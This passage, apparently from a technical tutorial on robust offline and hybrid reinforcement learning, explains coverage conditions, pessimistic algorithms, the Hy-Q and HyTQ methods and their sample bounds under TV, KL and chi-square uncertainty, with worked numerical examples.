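The coefficient multiplies every term in the bound, including those with ε_F and ε_G, which do not shrink as N grows. Poor coverage therefore magnifies the errors of an imperfect function family, and a larger log from the same source does not reduce this effect.

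Suppose a log has 10,000 transitions and one state-action pair has frequency 0.001, or about 10 records. If some policy and some model in the set visit that pair with frequency 0.02, the ratio of the two frequencies is 20. RPQ's condition requires this ratio to be at most √C, so C is at least 400 and the factor √C in the bound is at least 20. Compared with a log with C = 1, the learner needs at least 400 times as many records to guarantee the same statistical error, though this guarantee is probably loose. For root-mean-square errors, the same argument uses only the square root of the ratio, about 4.5.

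### What a log can reveal

When there are few states, the learner can count visits directly from the log, but the frequencies estimated from those counts are uncertain. A pair with true frequency 0.001 will usually have between 4 and 17 records out of 10,000, so the estimated ratio in the example could range from 12 to 50. Records from the same episode are also not independent, so ten visits in one episode can give the learner less information than one visit in each of ten episodes. When states are continuous, hardly any state occurs twice, so the learner needs a rule for grouping similar states before it can count visits.

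The numerator of the ratio is harder to estimate, because visits under the worst-case model depend on P° and on later values, and the learner is still estimating both. RPQ's condition also covers every policy and every model within the divergence limit, and nobody can list them all.

The learner can still partly check coverage by fitting a transition model to the log, using the dual to find the adversary's probabilities for its current policy, and simulating the policy with those probabilities. It can then compute the ratio of simulated visits to logged visits. If the fitted model is accurate, a large ratio is good evidence of poor coverage. A small ratio is much weaker evidence of good coverage, because another policy or model could give a larger one, and because a simulation based on observed frequencies never reaches states missing from the log.

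Poor coverage also shows in the results of training:

- **Overestimated values.** *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, lists these as a result of partial coverage. An estimate above the highest possible total reward is plainly wrong. There is also a stricter test if the learner can run its policy in the training environment. The nominal model belongs to the uncertainty set, so a policy's robust value cannot exceed its expected nominal reward. If the estimated robust value is clearly above the average reward in those runs, it is too high.
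- **Dependence on the random seed.** Where the log has many records, they largely determine the fitted values. Where it has few, the starting weights of a neural network can decide which action looks best. If several training runs fit the log equally well but choose different actions in some states, those states deserve a look at their counts.
- **Collapse under small perturbations.** A policy trained with ρ = 0.2 should not fail after a much smaller change in friction. If it does, the new friction may have taken it into states that the log lacks.

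None of these signs is conclusive, because an unstable optimiser also gives results that depend on the seed, and a badly chosen uncertainty set can also leave the policy fragile. The excess pessimism from a poor fit of g can also hide an overestimate elsewhere. Tracing the failed episodes helps show whether they go wrong in states with few records.

### Pessimism about poorly covered pairs

The standard offline remedy is to lower the estimated value of each state-action pair, with a larger penalty for pairs that have less data. This penalty is separate from the robust objective because it shrinks as data accumulate, while the uncertainty set does not.

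Pessimism weakens the coverage condition for a simple reason. Let V(π) be the true robust value of a policy, V̂(π) its estimate, and π̂ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The difference V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ has the highest estimate. If the estimates never exceed the true values, V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) is also at most zero. The only remaining error is in the estimate for the best robust policy, so the log only has to cover that policy. RPQ does not correct its estimates to ensure this, so its greedy policy may be one that it has overvalued, and its analysis has to include all policies.

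Shi and Chi apply this idea to the constrained KL problem with finitely many states. Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, estimates the nominal transition probabilities from observed frequencies and works backwards from the last step. At each pair it computes the robust backup, subtracts a penalty b(s, a), and replaces any negative result with zero. The penalty is

b(s, a) = the smaller of H and k · (H/ρ) · √(L/n(s, a)),

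where k is a constant, L is a logarithmic term, and n(s, a) is the number of times that the rarest recorded next state followed the pair. A pair with no records gets the full penalty H. The count of the rarest outcome matters because a KL adversary can put much of its weight there. In the earlier example with nine transitions to one state and one to another, n is 1, even though the pair has ten records.

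For an error of at most ε, DRVI-LCB needs on the order of

S · C_rob · H⁵/(P_min · ρ² · ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithms. C_rob is the clipped coefficient, and P_min is the smallest positive probability of any next state when the best robust policy acts under P°. There is also a minimum log size that does not depend on ε, which ensures that rare outcomes at the covered pairs appear in the log at all.

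Shi and Chi also prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed. When ρ is close to ln(1/P_min), which is a strong adversary, some problems require at least about S · C_rob · H³/(P_min · ρ² · ε²) samples, whatever the algorithm. When ρ is below about 1/H, some require at least about S · C_rob · H⁴/ε². Both bounds are proportional to C_rob, so on the hardest problems of this kind, every algorithm needs more samples as C_rob grows. The bound for small ρ has no 1/ρ² factor, which suggests that the number of samples needed does not have to grow without limit as the adversary weakens.

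Blanchet and colleagues extend pessimism to large state spaces with an algorithm called P²MPO. It collects all the nominal models that fit the log well, finds each policy's lowest value over these models and the uncertainty sets around them, and returns the policy whose lowest value is highest. The error is at most the summed model error over the H steps, multiplied by the square root of the robust partial coverage coefficient. P²MPO requires less coverage than RPQ, but it has to search over policies, nominal models and perturbed models together, while RPQ needs only two regressions per round.

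An ensemble of models fitted to the same log is a more practical way to represent missing data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises a policy against the worst model in an uncertainty set formed from such an ensemble. This kind of set mainly reflects uncertainty about the training environment, not a change at deployment.

### Lighter conditions for KL

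*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, November 2026) relaxes the coverage condition for penalised KL. Its learner replaces the expected value of the next state with −(1/β) · ln E°[e^(−βV)]. With β = 1/λ this is exactly the KL dual, so for positive β the problem is the penalised robust one. The algorithm also combines estimated transition probabilities with a penalty for missing data. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy, and only under the nominal model.

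The difficulty is then the number of samples rather than the coefficient. This number grows like e^(1/(λ(1 − γ))). RPQ's bound multiplies the error by the same factor, so its number of samples grows with the square of that factor. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 5, the factor is about 485 million and its square is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The new result is a large improvement, but a matching lower bound shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. The upper bound also divides by the lowest frequency with which the best policy visits a state under P°. If the policy meets a worn machine only once in a million visits, this division multiplies the bound by a million. The frequency does not appear in the lower bound, so a better analysis might remove it from the upper bound.

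Bahrami and colleagues also describe recent finite-horizon work that needs only single-policy coverage for a wider family of objectives, optimised certainty equivalents. The penalised dual for a general divergence has the same form, so lighter conditions may be possible beyond KL. Both results are for problems with finitely many states, though the finite-horizon work also extends to linear functions. For ordinary offline learning, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages over plausible models instead of taking the worst one, and proves that averaging needs strictly weaker coverage. Averaging addresses uncertainty about the training environment, so a robust learner would still have to consider visits under perturbed models.

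### When new data are the better cure

Pessimism keeps the learner from relying on guesses, but it provides no information about whether an untried action is good. If the workshop's log comes from the owner who never serviced the machine, DRVI-LCB gives servicing the full penalty and an estimated value of zero. The learned policy then runs the machine every day and has a robust value of 2.19, compared with 2.6 for the best robust policy. A few days of servicing the machine would close this gap, but more records from the same owner never would.

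The penalty can also make actions that appear in the log look worthless. With 10,000 three-day episodes of the workshop, ρ = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, L is about 14.4. Even with k = 1, the rarest recorded outcome must then occur more than 360 times before the penalty falls below its maximum. The theory requires a "sufficiently large" constant, so the number needed may be higher. In practice the learner would choose a smaller penalty and would need an environment in which to test it.

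How much this caution lowers the expected return depends on how often the best robust policy would use the pair. If the policy visits the pair at only one step, with probability at most 0.02 under every model in the set, avoiding it lowers the expected return by at most 0.02 × H. Pessimism is then reasonable, especially where exploration is dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a company that cannot put a potentially unsafe driving controller back on the road just to collect better data. The case for collecting new data is stronger when the log lacks a promising action at a state the policy always passes through, such as servicing on day 1, and the learner has a simulator or can try the action safely.

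New data from a policy that visits rare pairs more often can also help far more than the same amount of new data from the old behaviour policy. In the 10,000-transition example, suppose the learner runs a policy that visits the rare pair with frequency 0.02 in the training environment and records another 10,000 transitions. The pair now has about 210 records out of 20,000, and the ratio falls from 20 to 1.9. If no other pair has a larger ratio, the statistical part of RPQ's bound becomes about 15 times smaller. The old behaviour policy would need a log of about 2.2 million transitions to achieve the same improvement. Hybrid learning uses online episodes in this way, and its analysis can replace the ratio of visits with the transfer coefficient, which compares average Bellman errors.

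The calculation changes if the pair reaches a frequency of 0.02 only under an adversarial model. If no policy visits the pair more than 0.001 of the time under P°, another 10,000 nominal transitions add at most about 10 records of it, and the ratio stays at 20 or higher.

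## Adding online interaction: the hybrid algorithm step by step

HyTQ, the hybrid algorithm for robust problems, adapts Hy-Q, an earlier algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. The two share most of their steps and much of their proof, but the roles of the logs and the online episodes are easier to see in Hy-Q because it has no adversary.

### Hy-Q, the version without an adversary

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) builds Hy-Q from ordinary fitted Q-iteration. The learner starts with a log of K records for each of the H steps, then runs K rounds. In each round, it runs the greedy policy for its current Q-function, adds one new transition per step to the data, and refits the Q-function on all the data, working backwards from the last step with the usual target r + V(s′). Hy-Q uses no exploration bonus and no penalty for missing data.

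It can do without them because the two kinds of data limit different mistakes. Let V̂ be the learner's estimate of the value of the starting state, π* the best policy, and π_k the greedy policy in round k. The shortfall of π_k splits into two parts:

V(π*) − V(π_k) = [V(π*) − V̂] + [V̂ − V(π_k)].

The first part is positive only if the learner underestimates the best policy. If the log contains that policy's states and actions, fitting the log keeps this part small. The second part is positive only if the learner overestimates its own policy. When the learner runs that policy, it gets records from the states where the overestimate arises, and the next regression lowers the estimate. Song and colleagues call the result "explore-or-terminate". If the estimates are accurate in the states the greedy policy visits, that policy is about as good as any the log covers. Otherwise, it must be visiting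 states that the pool represents poorly, so the new records are informative.

They illustrate this with a two-decision problem. From state A, the action "left" leads to B, where every action earns 1, and "right" leads to C, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The family F contains two Q-functions, which differ only in the action to which they assign the higher value in C. The log covers only A and B, so both functions fit it perfectly. Both also assign equal values to the two actions in A, so the greedy policy may go to C and choose the wrong action. An offline learner cannot detect this error, but a Hy-Q learner earns 0 the first time it makes the mistake, and its next regression rules out the wrong function.

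Pessimism could also keep an offline learner out of C. But according to Song and colleagues, when the problem is large and coverage is partial, existing pessimistic methods either take too much computation or require stronger conditions on the function family. Hy-Q needs only least-squares regression.

The log has to stay in the pool throughout, because a learner that trained on the log first and then switched to online data would gradually lose accuracy on the states the good policy visits (catastrophic forgetting). With K logged records per step and at most K online ones, the log always makes up at least half of the pool.

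Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on two tasks that are hard to explore. The first, a simulated combination lock, has 100 steps with 10 actions each, and a single wrong action rules out the best reward. Random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Hy-Q solved the task with 500,000 logged samples and at most 25 million online ones. This total was 5 to 10 times smaller than the best online method needed. Hy-Q did so even when the logged actions were random, as long as the logged states came from a good policy. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, failed on that log.

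The second task was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. With 100,000 logged transitions, half of them from a random policy, Hy-Q was the only method that did well. It needed less than a tenth as many online samples as an exploration method designed for such games. Conservative Q-learning failed even with a million logged transitions from an expert policy. These results are strong evidence that a modest log can replace much exploration, although they come from only two tasks with five runs each. The experiments do not test robustness, because the learner was trained and scored in the same environment.

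### Whether logs reduce the number of samples

The theory for problems with finitely many states is less encouraging. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie et al., 2021) studies a learner that can run a given reference policy or any policy of its own. Let C* be the largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the reference policy's visits. With S states and A actions, running only the reference policy and learning offline from the data takes about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes, and ignoring the reference policy takes about H³·S·A/ε². The paper proves that every algorithm needs at least about H³·S·min(C*, A)/ε² episodes on some problem, so on the hardest problems no mixture of the two approaches does much better than whichever one needs fewer episodes. With 10 actions, the learner should therefore use only the reference policy if C* = 3 and ignore it if C* = 30.

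This lower bound applies only to a learner that can choose the ratio of offline to online samples, as *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) points out. A learner given an existing log cannot choose this ratio, and the logged samples require no further collection. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly counts only the online episodes. A worst-case ratio such as C* also fails to reflect partial coverage. It is infinite for a log that omits one important action, even if the log has enough data on everything else and the learner has only that action left to explore. Xie and colleagues themselves found that mixing can beat both pure strategies when the reference policy covers the best policy only up to a certain step, and *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) later proved statistical benefits for hybrid learning.

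More recent work focuses on partial coverage. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) studies problems with a single decision per episode, where the reward depends linearly on unknown parameters. The logged data may be enough to estimate some of these parameters accurately, so the online rounds only have to resolve the rest.

### Logs from a different environment

HyTQ and Hy-Q both assume that the log and the episodes come from the same transition model. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has a log from an old environment and wants the best policy for a new one. It proves that in the worst case the learner needs on the order of H³·S·A/ε² samples from the new environment, as many as with no log. Even a very small change is enough for this, such as a total variation distance of about 0.00005 at each state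 and action when H = 100 and ε = 0.01. If the learner does not know where the changes are, it has to check every state-action pair as precisely as if it had no log.

The log becomes useful again if the learner knows something about how the environment changed. Qu and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of each state-action pair either stayed exactly the same or changed by at least a known amount β. Suppose the workshop's owner replaced the machine, and we can infer from the manual that each risk either stayed the same or changed by at least 0.1. The learner then needs only enough new records to detect changes of that size, and it can keep the old records for every risk that did not change. Their algorithm, HySRL, has a guarantee that is at least as good as the best one for online learning, and better in many cases.

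*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) allows every transition probability to change by a limited amount. In a linear mixture MDP, the transition model is a weighted sum of known functions, and the learner must estimate the d weights. The learner knows an upper bound Δ on the distance between the old and new weights. It computes one estimate from the online data alone and another from the pooled data, and draws a confidence region around each. The pooled region widens as Δ grows. The learner then plans with the most favourable weights that lie in both regions. The online region limits the error even if the log is misleading, so the guarantee is worse than that of online learning by at most constants and logarithms.

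Over K online episodes, the regret of the online method grows like √K. The hybrid method's regret grows only like the logarithm of K if the logged data has good coverage, there are about K² logged episodes, and the shift Δ is at most 1/K. For 10,000 online episodes, leaving constants aside, that means 100 million logged episodes and a shift of at most 0.0001. When coverage is poorer, the shift must be proportionally smaller. In simulations with 5 states and 10 actions, the hybrid method was much better than the online one for small shifts and no worse for large ones. Zhang and Sinclair warn that pooling the data without allowing for the shift can cause the learner to keep making the same mistakes, so that regret grows in proportion to K.

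HyTQ pools its data without any such correction. In the constrained TV problem, a robust learner can partly compensate for an outdated log by enlarging the uncertainty set. If the log's model is within total variation δ of P° at every state-action pair, any mixture of the two models is also within δ of P°. A set with radius ρ + δ around the pooled estimate therefore contains the intended set with radius ρ around P°, at least when the estimation error is negligible. The larger set also makes the learner more pessimistic.

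### HyTQ line by line

HyTQ (pronounced "height-Q") stands for "hybrid robust total-variation-regularized Q-iteration". Its inputs are a penalty weight λ, the function families F and G, and a log with K records for each of the H steps. The log must come from the nominal model.

1. Set Q to zero for every step, state and action.
2. Take the greedy policy π_k for the current Q and run it in the nominal model.
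3. Record one transition (s, a, r, s′) for each of the H steps. One episode supplies them all.
4. Pool these records with the log and with the online records from all earlier rounds.
5. Begin at the last step, h = H, with the value after it set to zero. Fit the dual function by choosing the gₕ in G that minimises the average of (g(s, a) − Vₕ₊₁(s′))₊ − g(s, a), where g lies between 0 and λ.
6. Regress Qₕ on the targets r + gₕ(s, a) − (gₕ(s, a) − Vₕ₊₁(s′))₊, choosing the member of F with the smallest average squared error.
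7. Move back one step and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the first step is done. Then return to step 2 with the new Q.

After K rounds, the learner has K policies. The final policy picks one of them at random at the start of each episode, so its expected shortfall is the average of theirs.

The adversary appears only in steps 5 and 6. As in RPQ for TV with a fail state, the best g is λ everywhere, and the target in step 6 simplifies to r + min(Vₕ₊₁(s′), λ). HyTQ is then Hy-Q with the next state's value capped at λ. If each reward is at most 1, no next state is worth more than H − 1, so only values of λ below H − 1 are worth using. At or above H − 1, the cap has no effect and HyTQ learns an ordinary policy.

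In the three-day workshop with λ = 1.5, HyTQ's formula lets the adversary break the machine after any action, including servicing. On day 2, a worn machine is worth 1.9, which the cap reduces to 1.5. Running a worn machine on day 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. Servicing it is worth 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1, because the resulting good machine is worth 2 before the cap and 1.5 after it. The best robust policy under this adversary runs the machine every day.

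Suppose the log comes from the owner who never serviced the machine, and the learner's initial estimate for servicing on day 1 is 3. The greedy policy then services the machine in the next episode. The new record has a target of at most 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1, whatever the learner's estimates for good machines. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each pair, this one record is enough to switch the greedy policy to running the machine.

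Suppose instead that the log comes from an owner who serviced the machine every day, and the learner's estimate of the value of running it on day 1 is 1.5. Servicing has a higher estimate, so the greedy policy never runs the machine on day 1, and no later episode corrects the estimate. The learned policy is worth at most 2.1 instead of 2.35. Online interaction in HyTQ corrects overestimates of actions the learner tries, but it doesn't search for good actions that the log lacks. If the owner suspects that such an action exists, they can run some episodes that include it and add them to the log before starting HyTQ.

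### How the proof splits the error

Write T for the robust backup, so that T Qₕ₊₁ is the value that Qₕ should have if Qₕ₊₁ is right. The proof uses the same split as Hy-Q's, with robust values in place of ordinary ones. Panaganti and colleagues show that

V(π*) − V̂ ≤ Σ E[(T Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ)₊], averaged over the visits of the best robust policy π*,

V̂ − V(π_k) ≤ Σ E[(Qₕ − T Qₕ₊₁)₊], averaged over the visits of the learner's policy π_k.

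Both sums run over the H steps. The first adds up underestimates along the best robust policy, and the logged data have to keep it small. The second adds up overestimates along the learner's own policy, and the online data have to keep it small.

The visits in both lines are those under the nominal model, even though the values on the left are robust. This is possible because capping two estimates of a next state's value never increases the difference between them, and the backup averages the capped estimates with nominal probabilities. Another way to see this is that the TV adversary moves probability only to the fail state, whose value is already known to be zero, so every other state is at most as frequent under the worst-case model as under P°. The argument does not carry over to KL, whose adversary also raises the probability of other low-value states.

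### The transfer coefficient

For the part along π*, the proof needs a link between the errors that π* would meet and the errors on the log. The transfer coefficient provides it:

C(π*) = max over f in F of { Σ E_π*[(T fₕ₊₁ − fₕ)₊] / Σ E_log[|T fₕ₊₁ − fₕ|] }.

Here E_π* is an average over the visits of π* under P°, and E_log is an average over the log. A coefficient of 3 means that no function in F has underestimates along the best robust policy that total more than three times its absolute errors on the log. (The main text of the paper defines C(π*) with signed errors in the numerator, which can cancel. The proof uses the version above, which is never smaller.)

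Panaganti and colleagues prove that C(π*) is at most the largest ratio of visits under π* to visits in the log, but it can be much smaller. In the earlier example, one pair is 20 times as frequent under π* as in the log. If some function in F is wrong only at that pair, the coefficient is 20. If every function in F that is wrong at that pair is also wrong at similar pairs that are common in the log, the coefficient may be close to 1. So C(π*) depends on the function family as well as the data, and a more flexible family can raise it.

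In the worst case, C(π*) equals the largest ratio of visits, and the number of samples needed grows with its square, as it does for RPQ. The hybrid algorithm improves on RPQ because, for TV, the log has to cover only the visits of π* under P°, rather than those of every policy.

### The bilinear assumption

The part along the learner's own policy is a problem because, when the learner computes Q in round k, the pool contains records from earlier policies but none from the greedy policy for the new Q. The proof therefore has to relate errors along that new policy to errors along the earlier ones.

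Imagine a table for each step h, with one row for every greedy policy and one column for every candidate Q-function. Each entry is the average overestimate of that function along that policy. The bilinear assumption states that every entry is, up to sign, the inner product of two vectors with d components, one for the row and one for the column:

average overestimate of f′ along the greedy policy of f = |⟨Xₕ(f), Wₕ(f′)⟩|.

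The learner does not need to know the vectors. HyTQ requires this for two kinds of error, the one from regressing Q and the one from fitting g. (The published assumption uses the same f on both sides, but the proof also applies it to the current function along earlier policies.)

If a function has small errors under policies whose vectors span all d dimensions, it must have small errors under every other policy. It can have a large error under a new policy only if that policy's vector points in a direction that earlier policies barely explored, and each step has only d independent directions. With noisy data, the learner has to revisit each direction many times, and the total error over K rounds grows like √(dK).

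With finitely many states and actions, d is at most the number of state-action pairs, which is 6 in the workshop. It can be far smaller when the nominal transition probabilities have a low-rank structure, meaning a few underlying factors determine them. The assumption restricts only the training environment and the function families, so the perturbed models don't have to share this structure.

### The bound and what it costs

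With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of HyTQ over K rounds is at most of order

(√ε_F + ε_G) · K^(5/2) · H + max(C(π*), 1) · √(dK) · H · (λ + H) · ln(|F||G|/δ),

ignoring constants and further logarithms. As before, ε_F and ε_G measure how far the families F and G fall short of what the method needs. The regret counts robust value, although every episode runs in the nominal model.

Suppose for now that both families are good enough for the first term to be negligible. Dividing by K gives the average shortfall, which falls like 1/√K. For a final policy within ε of the best robust policy, the total number of samples is of order

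max(C(π*)², 1) · d · H³ · (λ + H)² / ε²,

again up to logarithms. Half of these are logged records and half are online ones. The table shows how the formula scales from a starting point of H = 10, λ = 5, d = 20, C(π*) = 2 and ε = 1.

| Change | Samples, in millions | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 1 |
| C(π*) from 2 to 4 | 72 | 4 |
| ε from 1 to 0.5 | 72 | 4 |
| Both of these | 288 | 16 |
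| d from 20 to 40 | 36 | 2 |
| H from 10 to 20 and λ from 5 to 10 | 576 | 32 |

Reducing C(π*) below 1 does not lower the bound further, because the learner still needs samples to learn along its own policies. For the workshop, with C(π*) = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 330,000 samples for a problem with three states. This absolute number means little without the constants, so the formula is more useful for comparing relative changes. For example, a better log that halves C(π*) would reduce the bound by as much as doubling the tolerated error.

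Robustness adds little to this bound. For any λ low enough to have an effect, (λ + H)² lies between H² and 4H², so the total grows like H⁵, as Hy-Q's does when total rewards can reach H. The two bounds are not exactly comparable, because HyTQ has a larger transfer coefficient and a squared logarithm in its bound. HyTQ also requires a lot of computation. Each round refits g and Q at all H steps, so a literal implementation performs 2HK regressions, as many as the total number of samples. A practical version would update a neural network in small batches, as Song and colleagues did for Hy-Q.

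### Approximation errors and other limits

In the main text of the paper, the term with ε_F and ε_G appears without any factor, but Theorem 5 in the appendix multiplies it by K^(5/2)·H. Dividing by K leaves (√ε_F + ε_G)·K^(3/2)·H in the average shortfall, so the guarantee eventually gets worse as the learner collects more data. The sample bound assumes that this term stays below ε/2. In the table's first row, K is 900,000, and √ε_F + ε_G would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to keep the term under 0.5.

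The factor seems to be much larger than necessary. The appendix first bounds the errors of the two regressions separately. Inserting those bounds directly, with K logged and K online records per step, gives a total of order K^(3/2) at most, and that growth comes only from ε_G. If G contains the constant function λ, which is always the best g here, then ε_G is zero. The remaining average shortfall is about H·(C(π*) + √d)·√ε_F, which does not grow with K. In the same example, an ε_F of about 0.00006 would then be small enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a good reason to include λ in G or to fix g at λ from the start.

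Other limits are harder to remove. The guarantee covers only TV, because the analysis for other divergences gives a bound that is exponential in the horizon. It also assumes a fail state at every step, which excludes environments where every state still offers some reward. F must satisfy robust Bellman completeness for every g in G, along every policy the learner might run. No matching lower bound exists for this setting, so it is unknown whether the number of samples has to grow with the square of C(π*).

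The paper also contains no experiments. Hy-Q's results suggest that the pooled regressions can work with neural networks, and RFQI's results suggest that capping high values can produce robust policies, but neither set of experiments tests the two together. A useful experiment would compare HyTQ with Hy-Q on the same log and the same number of online episodes, and score both policies in environments with changed physics.

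HyTQ does not train in such changed environments. Every logged record and online episode comes from the nominal model, and the adversary appears only in the regression targets. The same is true of the method of He and colleagues, which uses no logs and learns only from online interaction with the training environment. Someone running HyTQ can therefore leave the simulator's friction and failure rates at their usual settings. However, the learner then earns nominal rewards during training, so a rising average does not show that the policy's robust value is also rising.

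## Deciding whether the learner needs samples from the worst-case model

HyTQ relies on state visits under the nominal model. This works for TV with a fail state, but under KL and chi-square, errors in some states matter more than they would if weighted by how often the nominal model visits those states. How much more depends on how a robust backup propagates an error in the next state's value.

### How an error passes through one backup

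At one state and action, let B(V) be the smallest value of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) + λ · D(P‖P°) over all distributions P that the adversary may use. Let P_V be the distribution that attains it, which is the adversary's choice when the next states are worth V. Now suppose the learner has an estimate V̂ instead of V. An adversary facing V̂ could still choose P_V, though it may have a better option, so

B(V̂) ≤ Σ P_V(s′) · V̂(s′) + λ · D(P_V‖P°) = B(V) + Σ P_V(s′) · (V̂(s′) − V(s′)).

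This inequality expresses the fact that B is concave. It never rises above its tangent at V, and the slopes of that tangent are the worst-case probabilities. Exchanging V and V̂ gives a bound from the other side:

Σ P_V̂ · (V̂ − V) ≤ B(V̂) − B(V) ≤ Σ P_V · (V̂ − V).

For every divergence, the error in the backup therefore lies between two averages of the next-state error, both weighted by worst-case rather than nominal probabilities. The divergences differ in how far P_V can be from P°.

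Under KL, P_V(s′) is proportional to P°(s′) · e^(−V(s′)/λ). The dual gives the constant of proportionality, and the adversary multiplies each nominal probability by

e^((B(V) − V(s′))/λ).

The worst-case model makes every next state worth less than B(V) more likely. In the earlier three-outcome example, with next states worth 10, 4 and 0 and λ = 5, B(V) is 6.87. The worst-case model therefore multiplies the probability of the state worth 4 by e^(2.87/5) = 1.77 and that of the state worth 0 by 3.95.

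Under chi-square, if no next state is worth more than m + 2λ, the factor is 1 + (m − V(s′))/(2λ), where m is the nominal mean. Every next state worth less than the mean becomes more likely. In the example, m is 8.4, so the factor for the middle state is 1 + 4.4/10 = 1.44.

The TV adversary moves probability only to the fail state, where there is nothing to learn, so the backup error is at most the average of |V̂ − V| under the nominal model. Panaganti and colleagues point out that this step uses the nominal model in their TV proof but the worst-case model in their proof for general divergences.

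The table shows the effect of one error in the example. The learner believes that the middle state is worth 5 instead of 4.

| Divergence | Factor on the middle state's probability | Resulting error in the backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (nominal) | 1 | 0.100 |
| TV | 1 | 0.100 |
| KL | 1.77 | 0.163 |
| Chi-square | 1.44 | 0.140 |

The two bounds above are 0.150 and 0.177. The KL error is slightly below 0.177 because the adversary changes its choice a little when the middle state looks better.

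TV has an advantage because of the fail state. Suppose the worst next state is instead a robot that has fallen but can get up again, so that its value depends on what the learner does. The TV adversary in the example raises the probability of the worst state from 0.1 to 0.9, so an error there would count nine times as much as under the nominal model, compared with 3.95 times under KL.

With a fail state, the advantage also extends to the constrained problem. He et al. prove that a TV adversary with a hard limit never makes any state except the fail state more likely, and Panaganti et al. remark that HyTQ could be adapted to the constrained problem with a similar guarantee.

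### Five steps in a row

An error late in an episode passes back through one backup per step, so the factors multiply. Suppose a policy can reach some state only by entering the middle branch five times running, with the same values each time. (The KL and chi-square factors depend only on the differences between next-state values, so it is enough for those differences to repeat.)

| Model | Factor after one step | Factor after five steps | Visits to the state |
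| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | one in 100,000 episodes |
| TV worst case | 1 | 1 | one in 100,000 episodes |
| KL worst case | 1.77 | about 18 | one in 5,700 episodes |
| Chi-square worst case | 1.44 | about 6 | one in 16,000 episodes |

The TV factor of 1 is a maximum. If the middle state had a value above λ at any of the five steps, the adversary would move all of that state's probability to the fail state, and the factor would be 0.

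A learner that runs this policy for a million nominal episodes visits the state about ten times. Under KL, an error there affects the robust value as much as if the policy visited the state 176 times in a million episodes. Under TV, the state is as rare in the worst case as in training, so ten visits are proportionate to its importance.

### What the hybrid proof would require

HyTQ's proof uses the online episodes to limit the overestimates along the learner's own policy. Under KL or chi-square, these overestimates must be averaged over the policy's visits under its worst-case model. Online episodes in the nominal environment produce different visits, so the proof can't use them directly to limit this average.

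RPQ's offline proof assumes that the log covers these worst-case visits. Panaganti and colleagues stress that the worst-case model appears only in that analysis and that the algorithm never needs it. Online interaction is meant to replace such an assumption with data. If the assumption is about visits under the worst-case model, the most direct replacement is data from that model.

Discussing RPQ's coverage condition, Panaganti and colleagues write that the special structure of KL "forces us to get online samples from all the transition kernels" if hybrid learning is to bring an improvement. They call this requirement unrealistic in practice. The adversary's choice of model changes in every round, so a proof that does not track this choice must cover every model within the divergence limit.

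For general divergences, they write that "one would require online samples from the worse-case model", meaning the model that solves the minimisation in the robust Bellman equation. They attribute this to current analyses' dependence on bilinear models. They also report that reusing their TV approach for other divergences gives a bound exponential in the horizon, and leave better algorithms to future work.

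These remarks don't prove that the learner needs samples from the worst-case model. The paper has no lower bound for hybrid robust learning, and the remark about the horizon even suggests that enough nominal samples can give a guarantee for other divergences. The practical question is how many samples that would take.

### How large the factor can become

He et al. measure the mismatch with the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. This is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of a policy's visits under its worst-case model to its visits under the nominal model. In the five-step example, C_vr is at least 18 under KL.

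Their online algorithm, ORBIT, estimates P° from observed frequencies, computes robust backups through the dual, adds a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and runs the greedy policy. For penalised KL and chi-square with S states and A actions, the leading terms of its regret over K episodes are of order

KL: (1 + λ · e^(H/λ) · √S) · H · √(C_vr · S · A · K)

Chi-square: (1 + H/λ) · H² · √(C_vr · S³ · A · K),

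ignoring logarithms. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to C_vr. These results do not need a fail state, or any sample from another model. They do show that worst-case samples are unnecessary when C_vr is moderate, at least with finitely many states.

The learner does not know C_vr in advance, but under penalised KL it can calculate an upper limit. Take a deterministic policy and let Vₕ be its robust value. The robust Bellman equation says that Vₕ(s) = r + B(Vₕ₊₁), so the factor for a move from s to s′ is e^((Vₕ(s) − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/λ). When we multiply these factors along a path, all the intermediate values cancel:

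factor for the whole path = e^((V₁(s₁) − rewards so far − Vₕ(sₕ))/λ).

The factor depends only on how far the policy's expected total reward, counting what it has already earned, has fallen since the start. In the five-step example, this total falls by 2.87 at each step, or 14.3 overall, and e^(14.3/5) is again about 18. In the workshop with λ = 1.5, always running the worn machine has a KL robust value of 2.53. If the machine breaks on the first night, the owner has earned 1 and can expect nothing more. The total has then fallen by 1.53, so the factor is e^(1.53/1.5) = 2.78, and the risk of this breakdown rises from 0.1 to 0.278.

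Since rewards and values are never negative, the factor for a path is at most e^(V₁(s₁)/λ), which is at most e^(H/λ) if each reward is at most 1. This also limits C_vr for deterministic policies. He and colleagues note that ORBIT's bounds still hold if C_vr covers only deterministic policies.

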